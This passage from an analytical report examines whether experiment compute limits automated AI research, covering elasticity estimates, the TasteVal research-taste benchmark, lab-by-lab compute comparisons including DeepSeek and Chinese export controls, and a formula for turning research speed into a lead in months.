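Forecasters of an explosion answer that AIs could get more out of the four days even if they can't shorten them. Second Thoughts illustrates what a 2,500-fold speed-up would take, which is roughly what *AI 2027* expects from superintelligence. The AIs could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each one on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Any one of these would be remarkable. The last is the largest, and it works only if tests on small models predict what happens in big ones.

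### A ceiling on research speed

Economists express the objection in terms of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. If the elasticity is below 1, research on a fixed number of chips has a maximum speed, however much labour is added. Tom Davidson calculates this maximum in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that labour and chips matter equally today.

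| Elasticity of substitution | Top speed with the same chips (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI had used a value of about 0.7, from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. Progress would then slow, because ideas get harder to find and each new one needs more experiments. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply a maximum speedup of between 2 and about 100 times.

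The ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity when the elasticity is near 1. Raising it from 0.83 to 0.91 lifts the top speed from 32 to over 1,000. If better AI counted only as more labour, a multiplier of 25 would need an elasticity above about 0.82, and a multiplier of 2,000 would need one above about 0.92. To tell these forecasts apart, a researcher would have to measure the elasticity to within a few hundredths.

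### What four laboratories bought

The only published attempt to estimate the figure for frontier AI research is much less precise than that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and they looked at how the companies responded. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff and a company then uses 2 per cent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

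They calculated the elasticity in two ways. When they treated compute itself as what researchers need, it was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes and removes the ceiling. When they assumed researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

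The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to staff, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per employee, as an elasticity of 2.58 implies. The company has shifted its budget towards compute, as firms do when a good substitute gets cheaper. Now suppose its largest training run also grew sixfold. A test at that scale uses six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much. The company still runs as many of these tests per employee as before, as firms do with things they can't replace.

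Whitfill and Wu therefore can't settle the question without knowing whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Their data have serious weaknesses as well:

- Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu took one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong for that reason.
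- The headcounts include sales and administrative staff.
- Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, because only DeepMind and OpenAI had published accounts that they could use, and OpenAI's covered only 2016 to 2018.

The assumption about research compute also undermines the close fit of the large-experiment version, which accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data. Whitfill and Wu calculate compute per employee from each company's training compute, then use training compute to help explain it. Because the same number is on both sides of the equation, a close fit is little evidence that this version is right.

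Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio of one to three between experiment and training compute is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for a decade, but nobody has shown that it did.

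Whitfill and Wu reran both versions on parts of the data and with other methods, and describe the results as similar throughout. The large-experiment estimate did stay near or below zero, but the compute estimate was less stable. It fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a maximum speed of around 300 times today's, a limit that would barely affect most forecasts.

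In their model, a fixed ceiling rules out a software intelligence explosion unless each discovery makes the next one easier to find. They think this exception is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that the limited data count against a software explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether it does.

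Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could test whether experiments limit research by giving its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Varying the number of people would be expensive, so the laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, labour and compute are complements.

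### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks the estimates from ordinary industries understate the ceiling. Those studies typically observe the ratio of workers to machines changing by a factor of about two, while automated research would multiply labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. They mostly look at the short run, but over decades firms reorganise to use whatever input is plentiful, and the elasticity is closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks.

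He also argues that the number of experiments can grow without more chips, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of the largest models matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number because the largest run still uses the same share of the chips. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over the past ten years. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over that period, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero.

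His other replies depend more on judgement. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he thinks a top speed below ten times today's is implausible, which would rule out most of the estimates from manufacturing. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same kind of evidence for their multipliers, so his conclusion can't independently confirm them. He also points out that AI can improve by several routes, such as better training data or better software around a finished model, so a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it blocked all of them.

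Davidson settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, a range in which the limit hardly matters until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Although he makes the best-known case against the bottleneck objection, he puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at only 10 to 40 per cent. An explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

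Ryan Greenblatt made another argument against the ceiling by asking where today's laboratories stand on the curve. He imagined a laboratory with today's chips and a single employee, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal researcher. With an elasticity of 0.67 and the same assumption that labour and chips currently matter equally, the formula implies that no number of geniuses could make Bob's laboratory more than four times as fast. Real laboratories already work far more than four times as fast as Bob's would.

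The assumption of equal importance is clearly wrong for Bob, and Greenblatt sees no reason it should hold for today's laboratories. He estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while human labour has grown 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Companies spent a rising share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, that share should have fallen, and labour should have become the hard limit long ago.

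Davidson replied that laboratories pay enormous salaries for top researchers, and that those researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be a hard limit today. But he accepted that the historical argument is strong evidence against a low elasticity between labour and chips. The argument is weaker against the version with large experiments, because their number has not grown nearly as much. So Greenblatt's objection also does not settle how large a useful experiment has to be.

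### Whether findings from small models carry over

Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tried to answer this question using the history of language models. They sorted algorithmic advances into those that help at any size and those that help only when a lot of compute is available. They tested several on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that three of the advances that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, even on this small model.

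The second kind gave much larger savings, of 10 to 50 times or more, but only at scale. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for the text it is working on. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't scarce, so it seemed to help little. It became important once models were large enough to run short of memory. Josephson estimates that advances of this kind account for about 99 per cent of the compute that better algorithms have saved.

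If that is right, a laboratory that runs only tiny experiments will miss most of what matters. Josephson agrees with Davidson that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but says that "small" now means something different. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a frontier training run, but most outsiders can't come close to affording it. He thinks the laboratories with the most compute stay ahead by exploring ideas at this middle scale.

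The 99 per cent figure depends almost entirely on one discovery, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and some of its derivatives. The team ran its own tests at only one size, so its claim about large models relies on the published literature. It also left out the techniques that developers apply after the main training stage, which often use smaller models and many experiments. Experiments that need little compute have the best chance of working on those techniques.

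Cunningham and colleagues report broader evidence from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main training stage improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. The improvements have mostly gone to those who could afford large training runs.

There are two possible explanations for this gap. Good algorithms may need scale, in which case a burst of automated discoveries would bring little until the laboratory bought more chips. Or researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected ever larger runs, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise themselves. In that case, the past record would understate what researchers with a fixed number of chips could find, because they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work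 at the scale they have.

### Whether better thinking can replace chips

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much good judgement improves the results from a fixed amount of compute. It sets eight research tasks in areas such as curating training data and fine-tuning existing models. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100. For comparison, 24 experts, including former staff of leading laboratories, worked under the same limits with the same AI coder.

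The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach some result and the AI needs 10, the AI scores 2. The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much one model, Opus 5.0, thought about its experiments. Its multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. They then built a version that had to keep thinking while it waited for results. It wrote down numerical predictions before many experiments, listed the conditions under which it would stop one early, and read more of the literature. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version at its highest setting, but cost 53 per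 cent more. The interval for that 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain in efficiency.

This is direct but modest evidence that labour can replace experiment compute. One way it might do so is by predicting results, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. In a related test, the researchers gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score would repeat and the smallest error that random variation allows.

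The benchmark is much less informative about whether AIs can go further than people. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' results with less than half the compute, but when it used all 40 hours, its final results were only 14 per cent better on average than the best expert's. Measured by final results, frontier models have doubled their performance about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component. The models mostly tuned and combined known methods.

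The tasks also lack the conditions that worry sceptics, since each runs on one chip and gives a clear score within minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. No solution in the benchmark has to work on a larger model, so a high score does not show that small experiments predict large ones.

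If the recent trend carried over to frontier research, experiment compute would limit progress much less. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point makes experiment compute about 16 per cent more productive. They add this effect to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out research taste. With it included, progress in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself for most plausible values of the other inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive.

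### What the bottleneck does to a lead

A shortage of experiments slows the laggard as well as the leader, so it can weaken the case for an explosion without removing the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader has twice the laggard's chips, both have equally good AI, and automation has given the leader 100 times the research labour its human staff supplied. The laggard can run half as many experiments, but it has about two-thirds of the leader's labour because each extra copy of the AI adds less than the last. The table applies the formula with equal weights and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

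| Elasticity of substitution | Leader's speed (before automation = 1) | Leader's speed ÷ laggard's | Years of ordinary research the leader gains on the laggard in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

As the experiment bottleneck tightens, the leader gains less ground each year, and the ratio of its research speed to the laggard's approaches the ratio of their chips. People who reject forecasts of very fast progress because experiments are scarce should therefore expect a compute lead to have a larger effect on relative research speed. In the most constrained case, the leader does twice as much research as the laggard but gains only one year of ordinary research on it each year, so the laggard could still catch up.

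The ratio stays this high only if chips are the limit on experiments, but time can limit them too. If a training run takes a week however many chips a laboratory owns, both projects get 52 rounds of results a year. The leader can run more experiments in each round, but it can only use the results in later rounds. If progress depends mostly on the number of rounds, doubling the chips makes research much less than twice as fast. TasteVal's multiplier measures time saved on one chip, so it may not hold for a larger cluster.

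The laggard would also do better if small experiments were good enough. Labour could then easily replace experiment compute, and the leader's speed advantage in the example would fall towards 1.5, the minimum once chips also supply the labour. DeepSeek shows how much good methods can achieve with little compute. The final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours on a restricted Nvidia chip, the H800, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million hours on more powerful H100s. But these figures cover only final runs, not experiments, and Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations were the kind that work best at scale.

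Even if experiments continue to need a lot of compute, the laggard could offset its shortage of chips with better research taste. A laggard with talented researchers might manage this while people choose the experiments, but once AI chooses them, taste comes from the model, and the project that is ahead usually has the better model. In TasteVal, the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.59 and 0.45, a quarter and a fifth of Opus 5.5's score, though the uncertainty intervals are wide. At the recent rate of improvement, closing that gap would take six or seven months. Since the laggard gets the same help six or seven months later, this part of the leader's speed does not lengthen its lead in time.

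## Whether laboratories with more compute improve algorithms faster

If research depends on experiments that need chips, the laboratories with the most compute should already be improving their algorithms fastest. Companies with very different numbers of chips have competed for years, so comparing their records could test this.

### What a good test would need

Suppose two laboratories both need 100 units of training compute to reach a certain capability in January. In December the first needs 25 units and the second needs 50. The first has doubled its algorithmic efficiency twice and the second has doubled it once, so the first has progressed twice as fast. If the first also had four times the research compute, this would suggest a compute elasticity of 0.5. With figures like these for a dozen laboratories over several years, a researcher could check whether the pattern holds and whether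 differences in staff explain it.

The test requires data on the compute behind each laboratory's models, the capability of those models, and the compute the laboratory used for research each year. No public data set has all three. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend running AI for their own research, and they warn that published staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Figures for total research and training compute exist for only a few companies and short periods. The table combines estimates by Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, with one for Anthropic that Epoch AI took from press reports.

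| Laboratory | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 10 per cent |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 23 per cent |

Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax are Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

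Existing estimates of algorithmic progress don't help much in comparing laboratories, because they pool models from many of them. An Epoch AI essay from February 2026 collected such estimates and found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author wrote one of the studies and admits that it assumed every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which he calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the study's estimate. More direct comparisons between pairs of models also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists savings in training compute of between 2 and 400 times, and calls the method "quite unreliable".

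OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 had used about a fifth of the training compute. This probably means OpenAI's methods were several times more efficient than xAI's, because treating the models as two points on one trend would imply that algorithms improved fivefold in a month, or about 244-million-fold a year. The difference in efficiency would be weak evidence that laboratories with more compute improve algorithms faster, since xAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. But this is one pair of models, and outsiders can only estimate the training compute of either.

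### OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons

The most detailed study covers only OpenAI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's figures to reconstruct its spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025. They converted dollars into computation by guessing which chips the company used, how busy it kept them and what it paid for them. They then compared the result with the METR time horizons of the company's models, measured at a 50 per cent success rate. On a logarithmic scale, compute and time horizon both rise in nearly straight lines with almost the same slope.

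Two parallel lines don't show that one causes the other, so the three researchers add a model with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

- Y is the time horizon, and F is the function that turns effective compute into time horizon.
- C is training compute, and E is experiment compute.
- A is algorithmic efficiency.
- λ and β do the same jobs as in Forethought's formula, but λ now applies to experiments.

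In one model, experiment compute improves algorithms, and better algorithms and more training compute together lengthen the time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth makes the time horizon grow half as fast. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under this model, the slowdown would delay an AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

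The causal claim depends on the second equation, which has no term for labour. In this equation, a laboratory's algorithms improve only as fast as its experiment compute allows, however many human or automated researchers it has. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion. The study can't show that compute drives algorithmic progress, because that is one of its premises.

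The first equation was tested on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size. In both families, the time horizon rose with training compute along a fairly straight line, flattening somewhat among the largest models. Because the algorithms don't change within a family, this test can't show whether more experiments lead to better algorithms.

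An appendix adds human researchers, giving labour a weight of about two-thirds and experiments a third. With these weights, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without them. The result looks robust, but most of the slowdown now comes from smaller training runs, and the effect on algorithms alone shrinks much more. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, cutting compute growth to twofold slows algorithmic progress by about 30 per cent.

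A steady trend at one company can't show which weights are right. OpenAI's staff and revenue grew along with its compute, so any of the three could explain the trend. Separating their effects requires comparing laboratories whose compute grew at different rates.

### Old ideas that pay off at scale

Comparing laboratories would also be difficult because a laboratory that buys more chips can appear to improve its algorithms without discovering anything. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors showed how in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), where they trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. With 10^15 operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as many operations, it was 26 times as efficient. When they extrapolated to the 10^23 operations of a large modern training run, the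 efficiency gain from all the changes since the LSTM exceeded 20,000-fold.

The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together account for 88 per cent of that gain, measured in logarithms. Both ideas are public, but a laboratory that trains on ten times more compute than its rival gets more out of them, and the difference would appear as faster algorithmic progress in a standard estimate. This is a real advantage of having chips, but it comes from training compute, and extra automated researchers would not increase it.

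The 20,000-fold figure is shaky because it extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is the more likely explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If data explains most of the progress, the richest laboratories may improve faster mainly because they can pay for it, and less because of their chips.

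Large models make some discoveries possible. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or training it to reason at length, would probably have achieved little with a model as weak as GPT-2, so only a laboratory that already had a much bigger model could find out that these methods worked. However, Barnett found in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, which a university department could afford.

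Barnett's count includes only ideas that ended up in finished models, but a laboratory also spends compute on the ideas that fail. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that a company with plenty of chips may also be faster to find improvements that need little compute than a rival with fewer chips, because it can run many small experiments side by side and automate the search. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which reviews much of this evidence, concludes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established".

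### The American laboratories

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most compute of the American laboratories at the end of 2025, but a ranking by capability would look different. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) used Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as its standard for the frontier. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also had the highest score on TasteVal.

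Anthropic had done this with far less research compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Half of its compute went to research and training, which implies that it spent about $8 billion on them in 2025, twice Anthropic's $4.1 billion. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 0.5, OpenAI's research should have gone 1.4 times as fast. Perhaps the extra compute did give OpenAI that advantage, and Anthropic made up the difference with better judgement or a narrower focus. A single lucky or unlucky training run could also hide an advantage of that size over one year.

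Meta fits the claim less well. Its AI laboratory had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, fell well short of the best from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) refers to reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. Meta responded in part by hiring heavily for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which suggests that it thought it lacked the right people.

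The Meta case shows that compute alone doesn't produce good models, but it can't be used to estimate the elasticity. Nobody outside Meta knows how many chips the Llama researchers had while they were building Llama 4, and the estimate for the end of the year depends on guesses about how Meta divides its chips between its laboratory and its other AI applications. Still, Meta and Anthropic had similar compute, and their models ended the year much further apart than a twofold difference in chips would explain.

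### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known evidence that a laboratory can do well with few chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) repeats reports that DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and changed how the chips share work to make up for the slow connections between them. The H800 matches the H100 in peak processing speed but moves data more slowly. According to RAND, specification errors in the 2022 export rules let Nvidia sell this slightly modified chip to China.

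The well-known cost figure for DeepSeek's V3 model, less than $6 million, covers only the final training run. That run used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $4 million to $8 million to rent at the rates Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, all the research behind V3 cost between $19 million and $88 million. Even $88 million is less than a fiftieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

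Other estimates give DeepSeek much more compute, with the AI Futures Project's shares of world compute implying a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's level. The difference greatly affects what the case can prove. If the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.5, a laboratory with a fiftieth of OpenAI's research compute would do research seven times more slowly, while one with a tenth to a fifth would be two to three times slower.

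DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks four months after the first version of o1 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Part of that tenfold difference is due to R1's later date. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, four months account for a factor of about 2.2. The remaining factor of about 4.6 could reflect DeepSeek's own inventions, what it learned from OpenAI's model, and errors in the guess about o1. OpenAI also had those four months to improve its methods, and nobody outside the company knows how efficient they were by January.

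DeepSeek did invent useful methods, including one that reduces the working memory a model needs and another that uses less compute to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips may even help, because a laboratory with few chips has to try risky ideas that save compute, while one that spends many times more on each training run loses more if a risky idea fails. If so, a laboratory's output falls by less than one would expect from its chip count, which would make the compute elasticity smaller but not zero.

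### Chip controls as an experiment

American export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on this question, because they restricted Chinese laboratories' compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). If compute drives algorithmic progress, Chinese laboratories should have fallen further behind.

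The restriction on chip exports to China had too many loopholes to show clearly whether less compute slows algorithmic progress. China had access to the H800, and RAND describes how the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC unwittingly produced about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, giving China the equivalent of about a million H100s. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap hasn't changed much, and thinks this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

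The size of the lag is more informative than its trend. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, when the leader's and laggard's compute grow at the same rate, the lag equals the time compute takes to grow by the ratio between them. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold compute gap means a 20-month lag. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. At that growth rate, a seven-month lag would correspond to a compute gap of only 2.2-fold.

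The strongest Chinese laboratories may have more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai, but probably not half as much as the American leader. So either the model overstates the effect of compute, or Chinese laboratories get much of their progress from American research, or both. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an AI model that, according to Axios, rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. However, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only a fifth as high as Opus 5.5 on TasteVal, which is harder to do well on by imitation.

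If laggards advanced mainly by copying the leaders, they could skip experiments and put their chips into final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, having spent 23 per cent of its research compute on final runs, more than twice OpenAI's share. Z.ai spent 12 per cent, about the same as OpenAI. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are left out of the final runs, although that calculation understates the share. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but both Chinese companies spent most of their small budgets on experiments even though the leaders had already shown what was possible.

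Heads of Chinese laboratories have complained about the shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese business outlet in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than funding. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said more recently that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. They know better than any outside forecaster what their researchers would do with more chips, but they also have reasons to stress the problem, since it explains their companies' position to investors and strengthens the case for government support. Neither remark was specifically about algorithms. A laboratory short of chips also trains smaller models and serves fewer customers, so its head could complain even if its algorithms were improving as fast as anyone's.

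### Other causes of the same pattern

Compute and good research are linked partly because successful, well-funded companies can attract skilled researchers as well as buy chips. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI finds the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs.

Good models also bring in the revenue that buys chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic sought more compute because demand for its models was growing quickly. A chart of compute against capability would show Anthropic rising on both axes, and a reader might conclude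 that the added chips caused progress that came before them.

Several other factors make compute look less important than it is. Laggards copy the leaders, so their progress includes some of the leaders' research. The leaders also keep their best methods secret, which makes laboratories that publish look more inventive by comparison. And a company with many customers has less compute for research than its total suggests. Talent and success have the opposite effect, making compute look more important than it is, and no published data show which bias is larger.

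The result of a comparison between laboratories also depends on its date. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, one frontier laboratory jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up. A comparison therefore favours the compute-rich laboratory just after a jump and its imitators a few months later. DeepSeek released R1 a few months after such a jump.

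The best evidence that laboratories with more compute improve algorithms faster is where the major breakthroughs came from. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. Both companies have a lot of compute. But these are only a few breakthroughs, and the same companies also employed many of the best researchers in the field.

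Very large differences in compute seem to matter. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, and laboratories with a tenth of the leader's compute have come close without getting ahead. Differences of twofold or less have not predicted which laboratory does better, as Anthropic's success against OpenAI and Meta's failure against Anthropic show. In *AI 2027*, the American leader has at most twice the compute of a merged Chinese project, so ordinary differences in talent and management could outweigh that advantage while people do the research.

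Better data may come from stock market filings. Denain and Wu expected filings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic to show how much each spends on research compute, and Anthropic has since published its prospectus. Regular financial reports from several frontier laboratories would supply one of the three numbers that the test needs. The compute used to train each model would still be missing, and companies have little reason to publish it because competitors could use it to judge how efficient their methods are.

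## From a faster pace to a lead in months

To turn a speed ratio into a lead in months, a forecaster also needs to specify how much progress the projects have to make. Suppose two AI projects start level and differ only in pace, and the faster one takes a month to make a given amount of progress while the other takes 1.4 times as long. The slower project finishes about 12 days later. If they have to make ten times as much progress at the same speeds, it finishes four months later.

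### The lag formula

A formula for the delay comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one of a series of papers in which the economist studies how to slow AI development. The papers share one model and mostly the same assumed numbers, so they don't confirm one another. Capability is a number, F, that runs from 0, when AI can do all of a project's coding, to 1, when it beats top human experts in every field. The model sets the speed at which F rises:

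speed of capability gain = φ(F) × C^ε

- C is the compute that the project spends on research.
- ε (epsilon) is the compute elasticity of research speed. Gan assumes 0.5, the figure Forethought's formula gives for human researchers.
- φ(F) (phi) is research productivity, or how much capability a unit of research effort adds at level F. It can rise because better AI helps with research, or fall because ideas get harder to find.

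The time that each project needs follows in four steps if its research compute stays fixed.

1. Divide both sides by φ(F). One side now depends only on capability and the other only on compute.
2. Add up the capability side from F = 0 to F = 1. The total, W, is the research effort that the stretch requires. It is the same for every project that would be equally productive at each level.
3. A project with compute C supplies C^ε units of effort a month, so it needs W ÷ C^ε months.
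4. Divide the laggard's time by the leader's. W cancels, which leaves the compute ratio raised to the power ε. This is the speed ratio, s.

If the leader needs T months, the laggard needs s × T. If the laggard also starts the stretch d months after the leader, then:

lag = d + T × (s − 1)

The AI Futures Project judges that a leader at full speed would need about 18 months for the whole stretch, and Gan adopts that figure. If the leader has twice the laggard's compute and the elasticity is 0.5, s is 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The laggard then needs 1.41 times as long, or about 25.5 months, and finishes 7.5 months after the leader. If it also started three months late, it would finish 10.5 months after the leader.

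### Acceleration changes what a month is worth

Research productivity, φ, drops out of the formula when W cancels. The lead in months is therefore the same whether progress is steady, slows down or explodes, as long as the leader takes 18 months in total.

Gan assumes that research is ten times as productive at the end of the stretch as at the start, for the same compute. Compute also grows in the model, so the leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only three to cover the rest. By the time the leader finishes, a laggard with half the compute has supplied 71 per cent of the required effort. That would put it 71 per cent of the way if productivity had stayed constant, but with the tenfold rise it is only 44 per cent of the way. The laggard finishes equally late in both cases, but with the tenfold rise it has much further to go in the first months after the leader's success.

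With Forethought's median values, a leader with better algorithms gets a bonus of 3 to 4 per cent. This adds nothing to the lead in months either, because the laggard gets the same bonus when it reaches the same level.

### When compute keeps growing

Laboratories will probably add chips during an 18-month period. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which matches OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth in 2024 and 2025. At an elasticity of 0.5, a project's monthly effort then doubles every 12 months.

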